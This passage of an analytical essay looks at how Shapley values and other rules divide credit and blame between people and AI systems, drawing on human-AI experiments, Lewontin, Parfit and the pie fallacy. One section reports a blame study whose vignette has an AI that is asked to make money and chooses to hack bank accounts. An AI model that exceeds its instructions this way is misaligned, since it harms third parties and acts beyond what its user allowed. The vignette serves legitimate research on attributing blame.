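Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician should perhaps answer only for what they could have foreseen. A clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI might have foreseen the patient's response and their own later decisions, but not the AI's decisions. The clinician's blame would then be 73.5% (54.4% + 19.1%) instead of 100%.

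This seems a fair way to limit blame for a single action, but it does not divide the failure between the clinician and the AI. The clinician went wrong at step 10 by following the AI's recommendation, and the AI gets no blame for making it. Its 26.5% reflects only what it would have recommended afterwards.

### Shares of a test score

The most useful data on real people come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). Participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and others with a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the answers of 667 people to 396 questions. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%.

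For people who could use the chatbot straight away, the joint score averages 78% with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama, with each subject weighted by its number of questions. We also need a value for v(nobody), which could be zero or 25%, the expected score from blind guessing with four possible answers per question. The table gives the Shapley shares for both values, with the person's share first.

| Chatbot | Joint score | Floor of 0: person / AI | Floor of 25: person / AI |
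|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 31.25 / 46.75 | 18.75 / 34.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69 | 42.75 / 26.25 | 30.25 / 13.75 |

Raising the floor to 25 takes 12.5 points from each party, which reduces the weaker party's share of the total. The person's share falls from 40% to 35% with GPT-4o but rises from 62% to 69% with Llama. The floor of 25 is the better choice because neither party deserves credit for marks that guessing would have earned.

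Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these shares are not a guide to current AI. If a newer model answered every question correctly, and people using it did too, the person would add nothing to the AI's score but would still get 15.25 of the 75 points above chance, because they can answer some of the questions alone.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that people who do well alone are not always the ones who do well with AI. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 in the main analysis and 0.64 among people who had answered twice as many questions alone. The Shapley value gives half its weight to the solo score, so an employer who wants to find out who works best with an AI should look at joint results instead.

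### What counts as the AI working alone

GPT-4o's 71% comes from a test in which it could answer only with a letter. When Chang and colleagues let the models write out their answers, as a chatbot normally does, GPT-4o scored about 87% and Llama about 62%. People working with GPT-4o scored 7 points above its letter-only score but 9 points below its written-answer score. Using the written-answer scores lowers the person's share above chance from 18.75 to 10.75 points with GPT-4o, and from 30.25 to 18.75 with Llama.

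The results also vary a great deal by subject. This table uses GPT-4o's written answers and a floor of 25.

| Subject | Person alone | GPT-4o alone | Both | Person's share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 99 | 92 | 23 | 44 |
| High school mathematics | 41 | 85 | 70 | 0.5 | 44.5 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 73 | 52 | −9 | 36 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 8.5 | 50.5 |
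| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 27.5 | 26.5 |

People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone only in the moral scenarios, and that difference could be due to chance. In college mathematics, people alone scored barely above guessing, and people with GPT-4o scored 21 points lower than GPT-4o alone. The −9 is uncertain by about 11 points either way because it combines the errors of three measured scores.

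Chang and colleagues examined cases where GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself but the person using it got the question wrong. The chatbot had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, so most of the mistakes did not come from people rejecting a good answer. More often, the person had asked a different or incomplete question, for example by leaving out a number the problem needed. The researchers had switched off copying and pasting, so people had to put each question in their own words.

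So these people wrote the request as well as selecting. When GPT-4o worked "alone", the researchers gave it the full question and all four possible answers. The 87% therefore includes some human work, and the comparison partly measures how much worse the participants' requests were than the researchers'. The warehouse example has the same complication, because v(AI) depends on who describes the building to the AI.

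The choice of test also affects one of Riedl and Weidmann's main findings. They report that people improved on their solo performance even on questions the AI could not solve alone, which suggests that a pair can achieve something neither party could alone. But they identified those questions with the letter-only test, and the AI could probably have solved some of them by writing out its reasoning. Another of their analyses gives better evidence of a joint gain because it uses the written answers. On questions that both parties would probably get wrong alone, pairs scored a modest 4.6 points higher than they would have by always following the more accurate party.

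### When people can only take or leave the advice

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same methods to an older experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues that is much closer to pure selection. An AI showed 1,338 people its answer to each question, with its confidence and usually an explanation. They could follow it or choose another answer, but they couldn't ask the AI anything. Another 283 people worked alone. In two of the three tasks, people judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from the US law school admission test.

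The column for a perfect selector gives the score of someone who takes the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise does as well as a person working alone. The shares are points above chance, which is 50% for the reviews and 25% for the logic questions.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both | Perfect selector | Person's share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7 | 84.0 | 91.2 | 96.9 | 22.45 | 18.75 |
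| Beer reviews | 81.5 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 97.8 | 18.2 | 20.7 |
| Logic questions | 58.2 | 65.0 | 69.3 | 85.5 | 18.75 | 25.55 |

People working with the AI did better on every task than people alone or the AI alone. But their gain over the better of the two was only 38%, 36% and 21% of what a perfect selector would have gained. On all 23 questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people who didn't.

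We can use the published averages to separate the logic questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The shares in this table use a floor of zero.

| | AI right (65% of questions) | AI wrong (35%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 58.0 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| AI alone | 100 | 0 | 65.0 |
| Both | 82.7 | 44.4 | 69.3 |
| Person's share | 20.4 | 51.5 | 31.3 |
| AI's share | 62.4 | −7.1 | 38.1 |

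As with the vetoed disaster in the warehouse, the person gets the most credit when the AI is wrong, and the overall shares are averages of the shares when the AI is right and when it is wrong. But the 51.5 makes the person's performance look much better than it was. People who saw the AI's wrong answer got 44.4% of these questions right, compared with 58.6% for people who hadn't seen it. The Shapley value still credits them with half of what they could have done alone, which raises their share above 44.4.

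We can learn more about how well people chose from a simpler calculation. In every 100 questions, people gained 15.5 points over the unchecked AI by rejecting wrong answers and lost 11.2 by rejecting right ones, for a net gain of 4.3. An employer could use the separate gain and loss to decide what to train people in, which is hard to do with a share of 31.3.

The 4.3 figure may not generalize to other questions, because the test had only 20. When Riedl and Weidmann treated those 20 as a sample from all the logic questions the experimenters could have asked, the pair's advantage over its better member was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 9.9. The advantage on both kinds of review remained under the same analysis.

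### Pairs that do worse than their better member

Those three tasks are favourable cases. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people with AI did, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the result depended mainly on which was stronger. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

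*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, and that those from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall gain or loss. Human-AI pairs tended to lose on decisions and gain when creating content. The warehouse manager is making a decision, so the losses are probably the better guide to that case.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. With a floor of zero, the Shapley value gives the person 25.5 points and the AI 43.5. The person gets over a third of the credit even though accuracy would rise by 4 points without them. The fixed-order rule gives the person −4, which is more useful for deciding whether to keep the person in the process.

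Newer AI does not seem to have removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same three researchers, reports a loss of about a third of a standard deviation in experiments with generative AI. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the researchers say this needs testing in controlled experiments. If the finding holds, a manager who checks only what the AI can't know, such as the state of the floor and the doors, might add more than one who judges every plan as a whole.

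We can't use most of these experiments to split the credit because they didn't measure v(AI), the AI's performance alone. The experiments that did may differ from the others in ways that affect the result.

### Giving credit to pieces of information

A person can have useful knowledge and still lower the score by using the AI's advice badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, separate the value of a person's knowledge from how well they use advice by calculating how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the information each party provides. They define the value of a piece of information as the best expected result with it minus the best expected result without it.

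They applied this to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total value of the available information, people's own judgments about 15%, and the judgments people made with the AI's help only about 30%. If we treat these as coalition values, the shares are

person's share = ½ × 15 + ½(30 − 65) = −10

AI's share = ½ × 65 + ½(30 − 15) = 40

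An ideal decision-maker with both the AI's predictions and people's own judgments would do at least as well as with the predictions alone, so the joint value would be at least 65 and the person's share at least 7.5. The share of −10 describes what happened, while 7.5 is the least credit the person would get for their knowledge if it were used properly. The coalition values in Amin and colleagues' theory also assume ideal use, so shares based on them would measure potential rather than actual performance.

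Guo and colleagues use the Shapley value itself, but with pieces of information as the players instead of the person and the AI. In their example, an AI estimates house prices from features such as the year of construction. The usual method, SHAP, divides the AI's estimate among the features. Guo and colleagues instead divide the improvement the estimate could make to the person's own guess. The year of construction may have a large effect on the AI's estimate but get little credit, because people have already allowed for it in their guess.

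They tested this on 421 people, who guessed the prices of 12 houses alone and then revised their guesses with an AI's help. Some participants also saw highlights on the features to which the new method gave a lot of credit. The average error in this group fell by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for people who saw only the ordinary SHAP values and 6.0 for people who saw no explanation. The researchers had given this AI two features with disguised names and scales, so that it had information people couldn't use themselves. With a second AI, which used only features people could understand, the highlights did not help, and the error fell by 5.3 points.

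The test conditions were designed to suit the idea, but a firm could ask the same question about its manager's 30 points. If most of them come from knowing about the loading door, the firm could give the AI that information. If they come from many small judgments that nobody can write down, the firm will still need the manager.

### Estimating the four values

A firm that wants to calculate its own shares has to estimate four values, and each one requires an assumption.

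| Value | What to measure | What to assume |
|---|---|---|
| v(both) | Results when people work with the AI as usual | Measuring the work doesn't change how people do it |
| v(person) | Results of similar people on similar jobs without the AI | They try as hard, and are as skilled, as those who have it |
| v(AI) | Results when the staff carry out the AI's first choice unchecked | The AI gets the same information as when a person uses it |
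| v(nobody) | Results of guessing, or of leaving things as they are | This is what would happen without either party |

Measuring how well people do alone can change how well they do with the AI. *ChatBench* had some people answer each question alone before using the chatbot, to compare their two answers directly. With Llama's help, these people scored about 73%, compared with 69% for those who used it straight away. Having to think first may have helped them. Randomly assigning jobs to people with and without the AI avoids this problem, but it compares different people, so it needs more of them.

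These averages are enough to assign credit before a job is done. Dividing credit for a specific job afterward also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Even with a simulator, Triantafyllou and colleagues needed assumptions about chance events, and they acknowledge that such assumptions are "often violated in practice". They suggest using ranges of possible values when the assumptions fail, but then the shares may not add up to the total.

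### Why rare disasters are hardest

The logic experiment included only seven questions that the AI got wrong, even though it was wrong 35% of the time. If 2% of the AI's top-ranked plans are dangerous, a firm would need about 400 lists to get eight dangerous plans. If the rate were one in 10,000, it would need 80,000.

A small sample produces larger errors when the possible loss is large. Suppose the firm tests 150 top-ranked plans to estimate v(AI), and a disaster costs 10,000 points. One more or one fewer dangerous plan in the sample changes the estimate by about 67 points and the manager's Shapley share by half of that, which is almost as much as the manager's 35 points on an ordinary day. The firm would have to get the 10,000 figure from simulations or engineers' estimates.

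Testing the manager on lists with many dangerous plans would give more data on v(both), but the results might not carry over to normal work. Riedl and Weidmann found that people differ widely in how readily they defer to an AI, and therefore expect each person's accuracy to change with the AI's error rate. Someone who usually accepts the AI's answer will look careless when the AI is often wrong and excellent when it is nearly always right. People also tend to miss a larger share of dangers when dangers are rare.

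Because the Shapley value is additive, a firm can calculate the shares for ordinary savings and for disasters separately. It can estimate the savings shares from experiments and the disaster shares from engineering judgment, and publish them side by side. If it published only the sum, readers couldn't see that 35 points of it are fairly well measured, while one more dangerous plan could nearly double the total.

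## Is there a true share for these rules to find?

Even if the firm measured all four values perfectly, the Shapley value would give the manager 35 points and the fixed-order rule would give 30. More data can't resolve the difference, because both rules start from the same four numbers. Either one rule comes closer to the truth about what the manager contributed, or there is no such truth and each rule is only a way of dividing credit. Several arguments from genetics and moral philosophy favour the second answer, at least for causes that depend on each other.

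### Bricks and mortar

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Lewontin describes two ways for two men to build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, comparing the volume of bricks with the volume of mortar would be absurd. Lewontin concludes that we can assign amounts to the causes of a single event only if the causes are completely independent. He thinks it would be even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

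The warehouse where the manager and the AI improve separate halves is like the wall with two bricklayers. Anyone can inspect the two halves and find 45 points of savings in each. The warehouse where both are needed is like the wall with the mortar. Neither the AI's list of plans nor the manager's judgment in choosing one achieves anything without the other. The Shapley value gives each party 45 here too, but no inspection of the building could confirm that figure, because it comes from the symmetry condition. A rule that counts only one joining order would give all 90 points to whoever joins last.

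The main example may be harder than it looks. The solo values add up to only 10 more than the joint value, but that 10 is a net figure. Here are two ways the same coalition values of 40, 60 and 90 could arise.

| Who could have saved the points | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Only the manager | 30 | 0 |
| Only the AI | 50 | 20 |
| Either of them alone | 10 | 40 |
| Only the two together | 0 | 30 |
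| Total | 90 | 90 |

The manager's Shapley share is 35 in both cases. In the first, it is the 30 points that only the manager could have saved plus half of the 10 that either could have saved. In the second, it is half of the 40 plus half of the 30, and none of it is the manager's alone. The second case probably describes a selector better, because the manager's 30 extra points came from choosing a plan the AI had written. If so, 70 of the 90 points have no single owner, and the Shapley value splits them equally because it has to split them somehow.

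This objection applies to turning the four coalition values into shares, not to the values themselves. Lewontin thinks geneticists should study the *norm of reaction*, a table of what each combination of genes and environment would produce. The four values are a small table of the same kind. Whether the warehouse saves 30 points more with the manager than with an unchecked AI is a matter of fact.

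### Comparing many jobs instead of one

Geneticists often avoid the problem by asking how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with genes and how much with environment, instead of dividing one person's height between the two. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes wide agreement that crediting either factor in a single case makes no sense, but thinks one of them may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population.

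A firm with many warehouses could do the same with its managers and AIs. Suppose it has two AIs and two kinds of manager, and that savings depend on which AI works with which kind of manager.

| | Weak AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manager who knows the building | 40 | 90 |
| Newcomer | 40 | 60 |

If one firm has the strong AI in every warehouse and another has only managers who know their buildings, all the variation in savings comes from the managers in the first firm and from the AIs in the second. A warehouse that saves 90 could belong to either firm, and its manager and AI would have done the same work in both. The result describes a firm's mix of managers and AIs.

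Lewontin also warns that removing one source of variation can increase the total. Suppose half of the managers are newcomers and a tenth of the warehouses have the strong AI. The variance of the savings is about 133. Giving every warehouse the strong AI removes the differences between AIs, but the variance rises to 225 because the choice of manager now matters more. So a firm that traces nearly all its variation to managers shouldn't conclude that a new AI would change little. Lewontin makes the same point about inherited diseases, some of which doctors can treat by changing the patient's environment even if all the variation is genetic.

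### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) had a different objection to dividing a total among contributors. In *Reasons and Persons* he calls this the Share-of-the-Total View and argues that it leads people to do the wrong thing.

In his First Rescue Mission, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise them. Four others are ready to do it. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten people on your own. On this view, your share if you join is 20 lives, which is more than 10, so you should join. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, and the ten people die. If we treat the mission as a game with five players, any four of whom can save the miners, your Shapley share is also 20.

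In the Second Rescue Mission, only three other people can help, so the hundred miners will die without you. You could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Your equal share of the mission is 25 lives. If you leave because 50 is more than 25, you save fifty people and the hundred miners die.

Parfit tries to repair the view by counting how your joining changes the others' shares. In the first mission, your joining reduces each of the other four shares from 25 to 20, so he subtracts the 20 lives they lose from your 20 and gets zero. In the second, your joining raises each of the other three shares from zero to 25, so he adds 75 to your 25 and gets 100. Both answers are now right, but the repaired view is the difference-made rule. In the second mission, it gives each of the four people credit for all 100 lives. Parfit accepts this total of 400 because each of them does save 100 people, with the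 help of the others.

This argument is convincing about decisions but less so about records, because the way credit is divided after a rescue doesn't change who was saved. Sempere's defence of the Shapley value was partly about such records, where credits adding up to 400 lives would cause confusion if a hundred people had been saved.

Parfit's Third Rescue Mission is harder for the difference-made rule. Five people stand on the platform when four would have been enough, so none of them makes a difference and the rule gives each zero credit. Parfit says that the five *together* save the miners. More generally, he holds that an act can be right or wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together help or harm people. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports an objection from the philosopher Ben Eggleston. He thinks this principle commits Parfit to the view that merely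 taking part can matter morally, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting shares. But Parfit can credit the group without dividing its achievement. In the warehouse where either party would do, we can likewise say that the manager and the AI together saved 90 points, without giving either a share.

### Is responsibility a pie?

Every rule that meets the efficiency condition divides a fixed total. In 1985 the philosopher Michael Zimmerman questioned whether moral responsibility has such a total. He observed that talk of "sharing" responsibility suggests there is a fixed amount of it, so that each person's part shrinks as more people become involved. He denied that this ever happens. The mistake was later named the *pie fallacy*.

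Suppose a gunman kills someone with one shot. In a second case, two gunmen fire at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. In a third, the victim is unusually tough and dies only because both shots hit. The table compares one gunman's responsibility in each case under several accounts. In Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's account, the score is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the gunman's action decisive.

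| | One gunman | Either shot would kill | Both shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-made rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Chockler and Halpern's score | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Zimmerman | Full | Full | Full |

The middle column is the strongest evidence against treating responsibility as a fixed total to be divided. The gunman fires the same deadly shot as in the first column, and it is hard to believe that he becomes half as responsible because a stranger also fired.

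The last column is more doubtful. Someone can reject the pie and still disagree with Zimmerman here, by arguing that each shot only partly caused the death. But the second gunman takes no responsibility away from the first. If the second gun had fallen off a shelf and gone off, the first gunman would be just as responsible.

In the warehouse, suppose that the AI proposes the dangerous plan, one signature is enough to start work, and the manager signs without reading. Counting only the loss of 10,000 points, the manager's Shapley share is 5,000. If a colleague also signs without reading, the manager's share falls to 1,667, even though the manager's signature would still have been enough. This is clearly wrong as a guide to discipline. The firm wants each of them to read the plan as if nobody else will, and a rule that reduces people's blame because their colleagues were careless too will encourage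 the opposite.

Using causal measures for moral purposes may raise a more general problem. Bernstein argues in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* that the leading theories of causation can't capture the causal differences that matter when we judge people's contributions.

### When there is a sum to divide

These objections don't help someone who has to divide money. A man who mixes mortar and a man who lays bricks can agree on equal halves or an hourly wage without believing that either figure measures their part of the wall. If a contract sets aside a fixed bonus for the manager and the AI's supplier, the firm needs some rule for dividing it.

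The Shapley value is a reasonable convention for dividing the credit. Both sides might accept its conditions in advance, since the rule divides the whole sum, treats interchangeable parties equally and gives nothing to a party that changes nothing. On this reading, Shapley's theorem proves which convention meets those terms, but not that the manager contributed 35 points.

The facts still limit which conventions make sense. In the warehouse with separate halves, it would be wrong to say that the manager saved 60 of the 90 points. A convention is needed only to divide the points that either party could have saved alone, or that took both to save.

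This defence applies where giving one party more means giving another less. That is true of a bonus pool and of annual accounts, because the warehouse saved each dollar only once. It is usually true of compensation, because the payments together should cover the victim's loss. It isn't true of reprimands, apologies or praise. A firm can hold the manager fully answerable for signing a plan without reading it and the supplier fully answerable for the software that proposed it, even if the two have to split the cost.

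So the defence covers bookkeeping and payment, but very little of what people usually mean by accountability. It doesn't cover decisions about staffing or software either, because those depend on differences such as the manager's 30 points, which need not sum to any particular total.

### Does the Shapley value blame whoever does the most?

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also object that using the Shapley value to assign blame tends to put it on agents who contribute more to a task. They add that existing methods, including this one, measure what agents caused, when they should measure agents against the standard we expect of a responsible AI.

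Their own framework covers a process in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They compare each failure with what would have happened if a person had decided every case. A failure is *inevitable* if the person would have made the same mistake, and *avoidable* otherwise.

| Type of failure | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Inevitable, and the AI flagged the case | The person |
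| Inevitable, and the AI didn't flag it | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

They tried this on chest X-rays, using a weak image-recognition network as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor, so no people took part. The combined system made 2 inevitable errors that the AI had flagged, 83 inevitable errors that it hadn't, and 73 avoidable errors. The "doctor" was therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors.

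The first complaint is partly right. Suppose an AI reads 900 scans and gets 9 wrong, while a doctor reads 100 and gets 5 wrong. If each error harms one patient, the Shapley value assigns 9 units of blame to the AI and 5 to the doctor. The AI gets more blame, despite being far more accurate, because it read more scans. But this result comes from the choice of baseline. If the hospital expects 2 errors per hundred scans and counts only the excess, the doctor has made 3 errors too many and the AI 9 fewer than expected, so the Shapley value assigns blame only to the doctor. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, which Qi and colleagues cite to support their complaint, is about explaining predictions and doesn't show that the rule assigns blame to the wrong people.

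A firm can address their second, stronger complaint without giving up the Shapley value. Mu and Najib already compare each agent's behaviour with the best it could have done, and the firm could instead compare it with a more modest standard.

The framework also has trouble with a person who sees every case, as the warehouse manager does. Suppose the manager approves the dangerous plan. If the manager, planning alone, would also have put the racking on the weak floor, the failure is inevitable and flagged, so the manager is responsible. If the manager would never have made that mistake alone, the failure is avoidable, and the AI and its designers are responsible. This means a manager who knew better is excused for approving the plan, while one who didn't gets all the blame. Such cases do happen. In the experiment with law-school logic questions, people who saw the AI's wrong answers did worse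 than people who hadn't.

For the 83 unflagged errors, flagging the case would by definition have changed nothing, because the "doctor" would have made the same mistake. Qi and colleagues blame the AI anyway because they think a responsible AI should always consider asking for help. That duty is sensible, but failing in it is different from causing harm. A hospital would do better to keep two records, one of errors that a referral would have prevented and one of referrals that the AI should have made.

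### The other car's brakes

Mu and Najib's framework shows how hard it is to combine a fixed total with judgments about individuals. In their example of two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction, the first car bears 0.64 of the responsibility and the second 0.24, because the first was more likely to stop if it braked. They add that if braking would certainly have stopped the second car, it would seem reasonable to hold that car more responsible.

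We can calculate what their method gives in that case. If the second car brakes, there is now no crash, whatever the first car does. If only the first car brakes, the chance of a crash is still 0.2.

first car's share = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.4

second car's share = ½(0.2 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.6

The second car's share rises, as it should. But the first car's share falls from 0.64 to 0.4, even though it has the same brakes and did the same thing. A defender of this result can say that the first car's failure to brake now matters in fewer situations, because the second car would have prevented the crash by itself if it had braked. Someone who rejects the idea that credit is a pie to be divided will reply that the second car didn't brake, so the first car's failure mattered just as much as before.

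Both describe the example correctly. They disagree about whether responsibility should depend on situations that didn't occur, and the probabilities can't settle that. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to define moral responsibility. But they also study agents that weigh their own responsibility against rewards such as a shorter journey, and the choice of rule affects those agents' incentives. For example, a car that expected the other not to brake would have less to lose by not braking itself if the other had perfect brakes.

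### What people consider a fair division

If the mathematics leaves the choice open, we might ask people what they consider fair. Some economists think any theory of fairness should be tested against such judgments. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked impartial observers to divide money among people who had earned it together. A mixture of an equal split and the Shapley value described the observers' divisions well. In the warehouse, an even mixture would give the manager 40 points, halfway between 35 and 45.

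Their games gave no value to anyone working alone. *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) used games in which individuals could earn something by themselves, and found that the mixture no longer fitted. Participants read about three people playing a video game together, saw how much gold each combination of players could earn, and divided 60 pieces among the three. After removing careless answers, the researchers had 75 participants in one experiment and 74 in another.

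Participants respected symmetry in 86.7% of the divisions that tested it, but they mostly ignored the null-player condition. In the four games with a player who never changed what any group earned, only 11% of the divisions gave that player nothing.

Additivity often failed too. In one test, the researchers raised what each player could earn alone by the same amount and changed nothing else. Additivity and symmetry together imply that the division should stay the same, but it did in only 58.1% of comparisons, and most of those came from people who split everything equally in every game.

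For a selector, the most relevant result concerns what each player could earn alone. In one game, Alice could earn 20 alone and Bob only 5, but Bob added more than Alice to what the third player could earn, and their Shapley shares were equal at 25 each. Most participants who departed from an equal split favoured Alice. Bob resembles a person who plans poorly but chooses well, so people may undervalue good choosing even more than the Shapley value does. This evidence is indirect, because none of the players proposed or selected anything. The game's story may also have influenced participants, one of whom remarked that players in such games usually share their loot evenly.

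### When a person and an AI swap places

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about a crime. In the basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. In another version, the user orders the hacking. The researchers then swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out. The table shows the average blame for each role, on a scale from 0 to 100.

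| Role | Filled by an AI | Filled by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 57 | 87 |
| Carries out that order | 47 | 87 |
| Asks only for money | 26 | 50 |
| Decides to hack in order to get it | 74 | 94 |

People assign a human 20 to 40 points more blame than an AI in the same role, and their ratings of how much each caused the harm follow the same pattern. But when a user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they blamed the AI more, giving it 74 points and the user 50.

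No rule based on coalition values alone could reproduce the table. Swapping the person and the AI doesn't change the four values if both would do the same thing in a given role, so such a rule would give each role the same share whoever filled it. Participants also considered more than who made the difference. When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the harm was about equally unlikely without the user and without the AI, yet they gave the user 87 for blame and the AI 47. Carro and Lagnado suspect that people see an AI following orders as having little freedom to refuse.

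The results are mixed on whether people treat blame as a fixed total to be divided. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, and in the basic story the two averages added up to more than 120, so they weren't dividing a fixed 100. But when the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. A supplier might therefore reduce its customers' blame, or a customer its own, just by describing the software in more detail.

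The way researchers ask the question also affects the answer. d'Eon and Larson's participants had to make their shares add up to 60, so the experiment couldn't test efficiency. Carro and Lagnado's participants could give everyone 100, so their shares didn't have to add up to a fixed total. Neither experiment shows whether there really is a fixed total.

Judgments like these help predict how people will react. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so a jury may well blame a manager more than an AI for the same mistake. A firm that plans to pay bonuses by Shapley share should expect complaints when someone who took part gets nothing.

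But a popular division can still be wrong about who contributed what. Most participants gave gold to a player who had added none, perhaps out of kindness or fellowship. If people blame a manager more than they would blame an AI in the same position, they may have good reason to believe the manager was free to refuse, or they may be prejudiced. To find out which, the firm would have to check how free the manager actually was.
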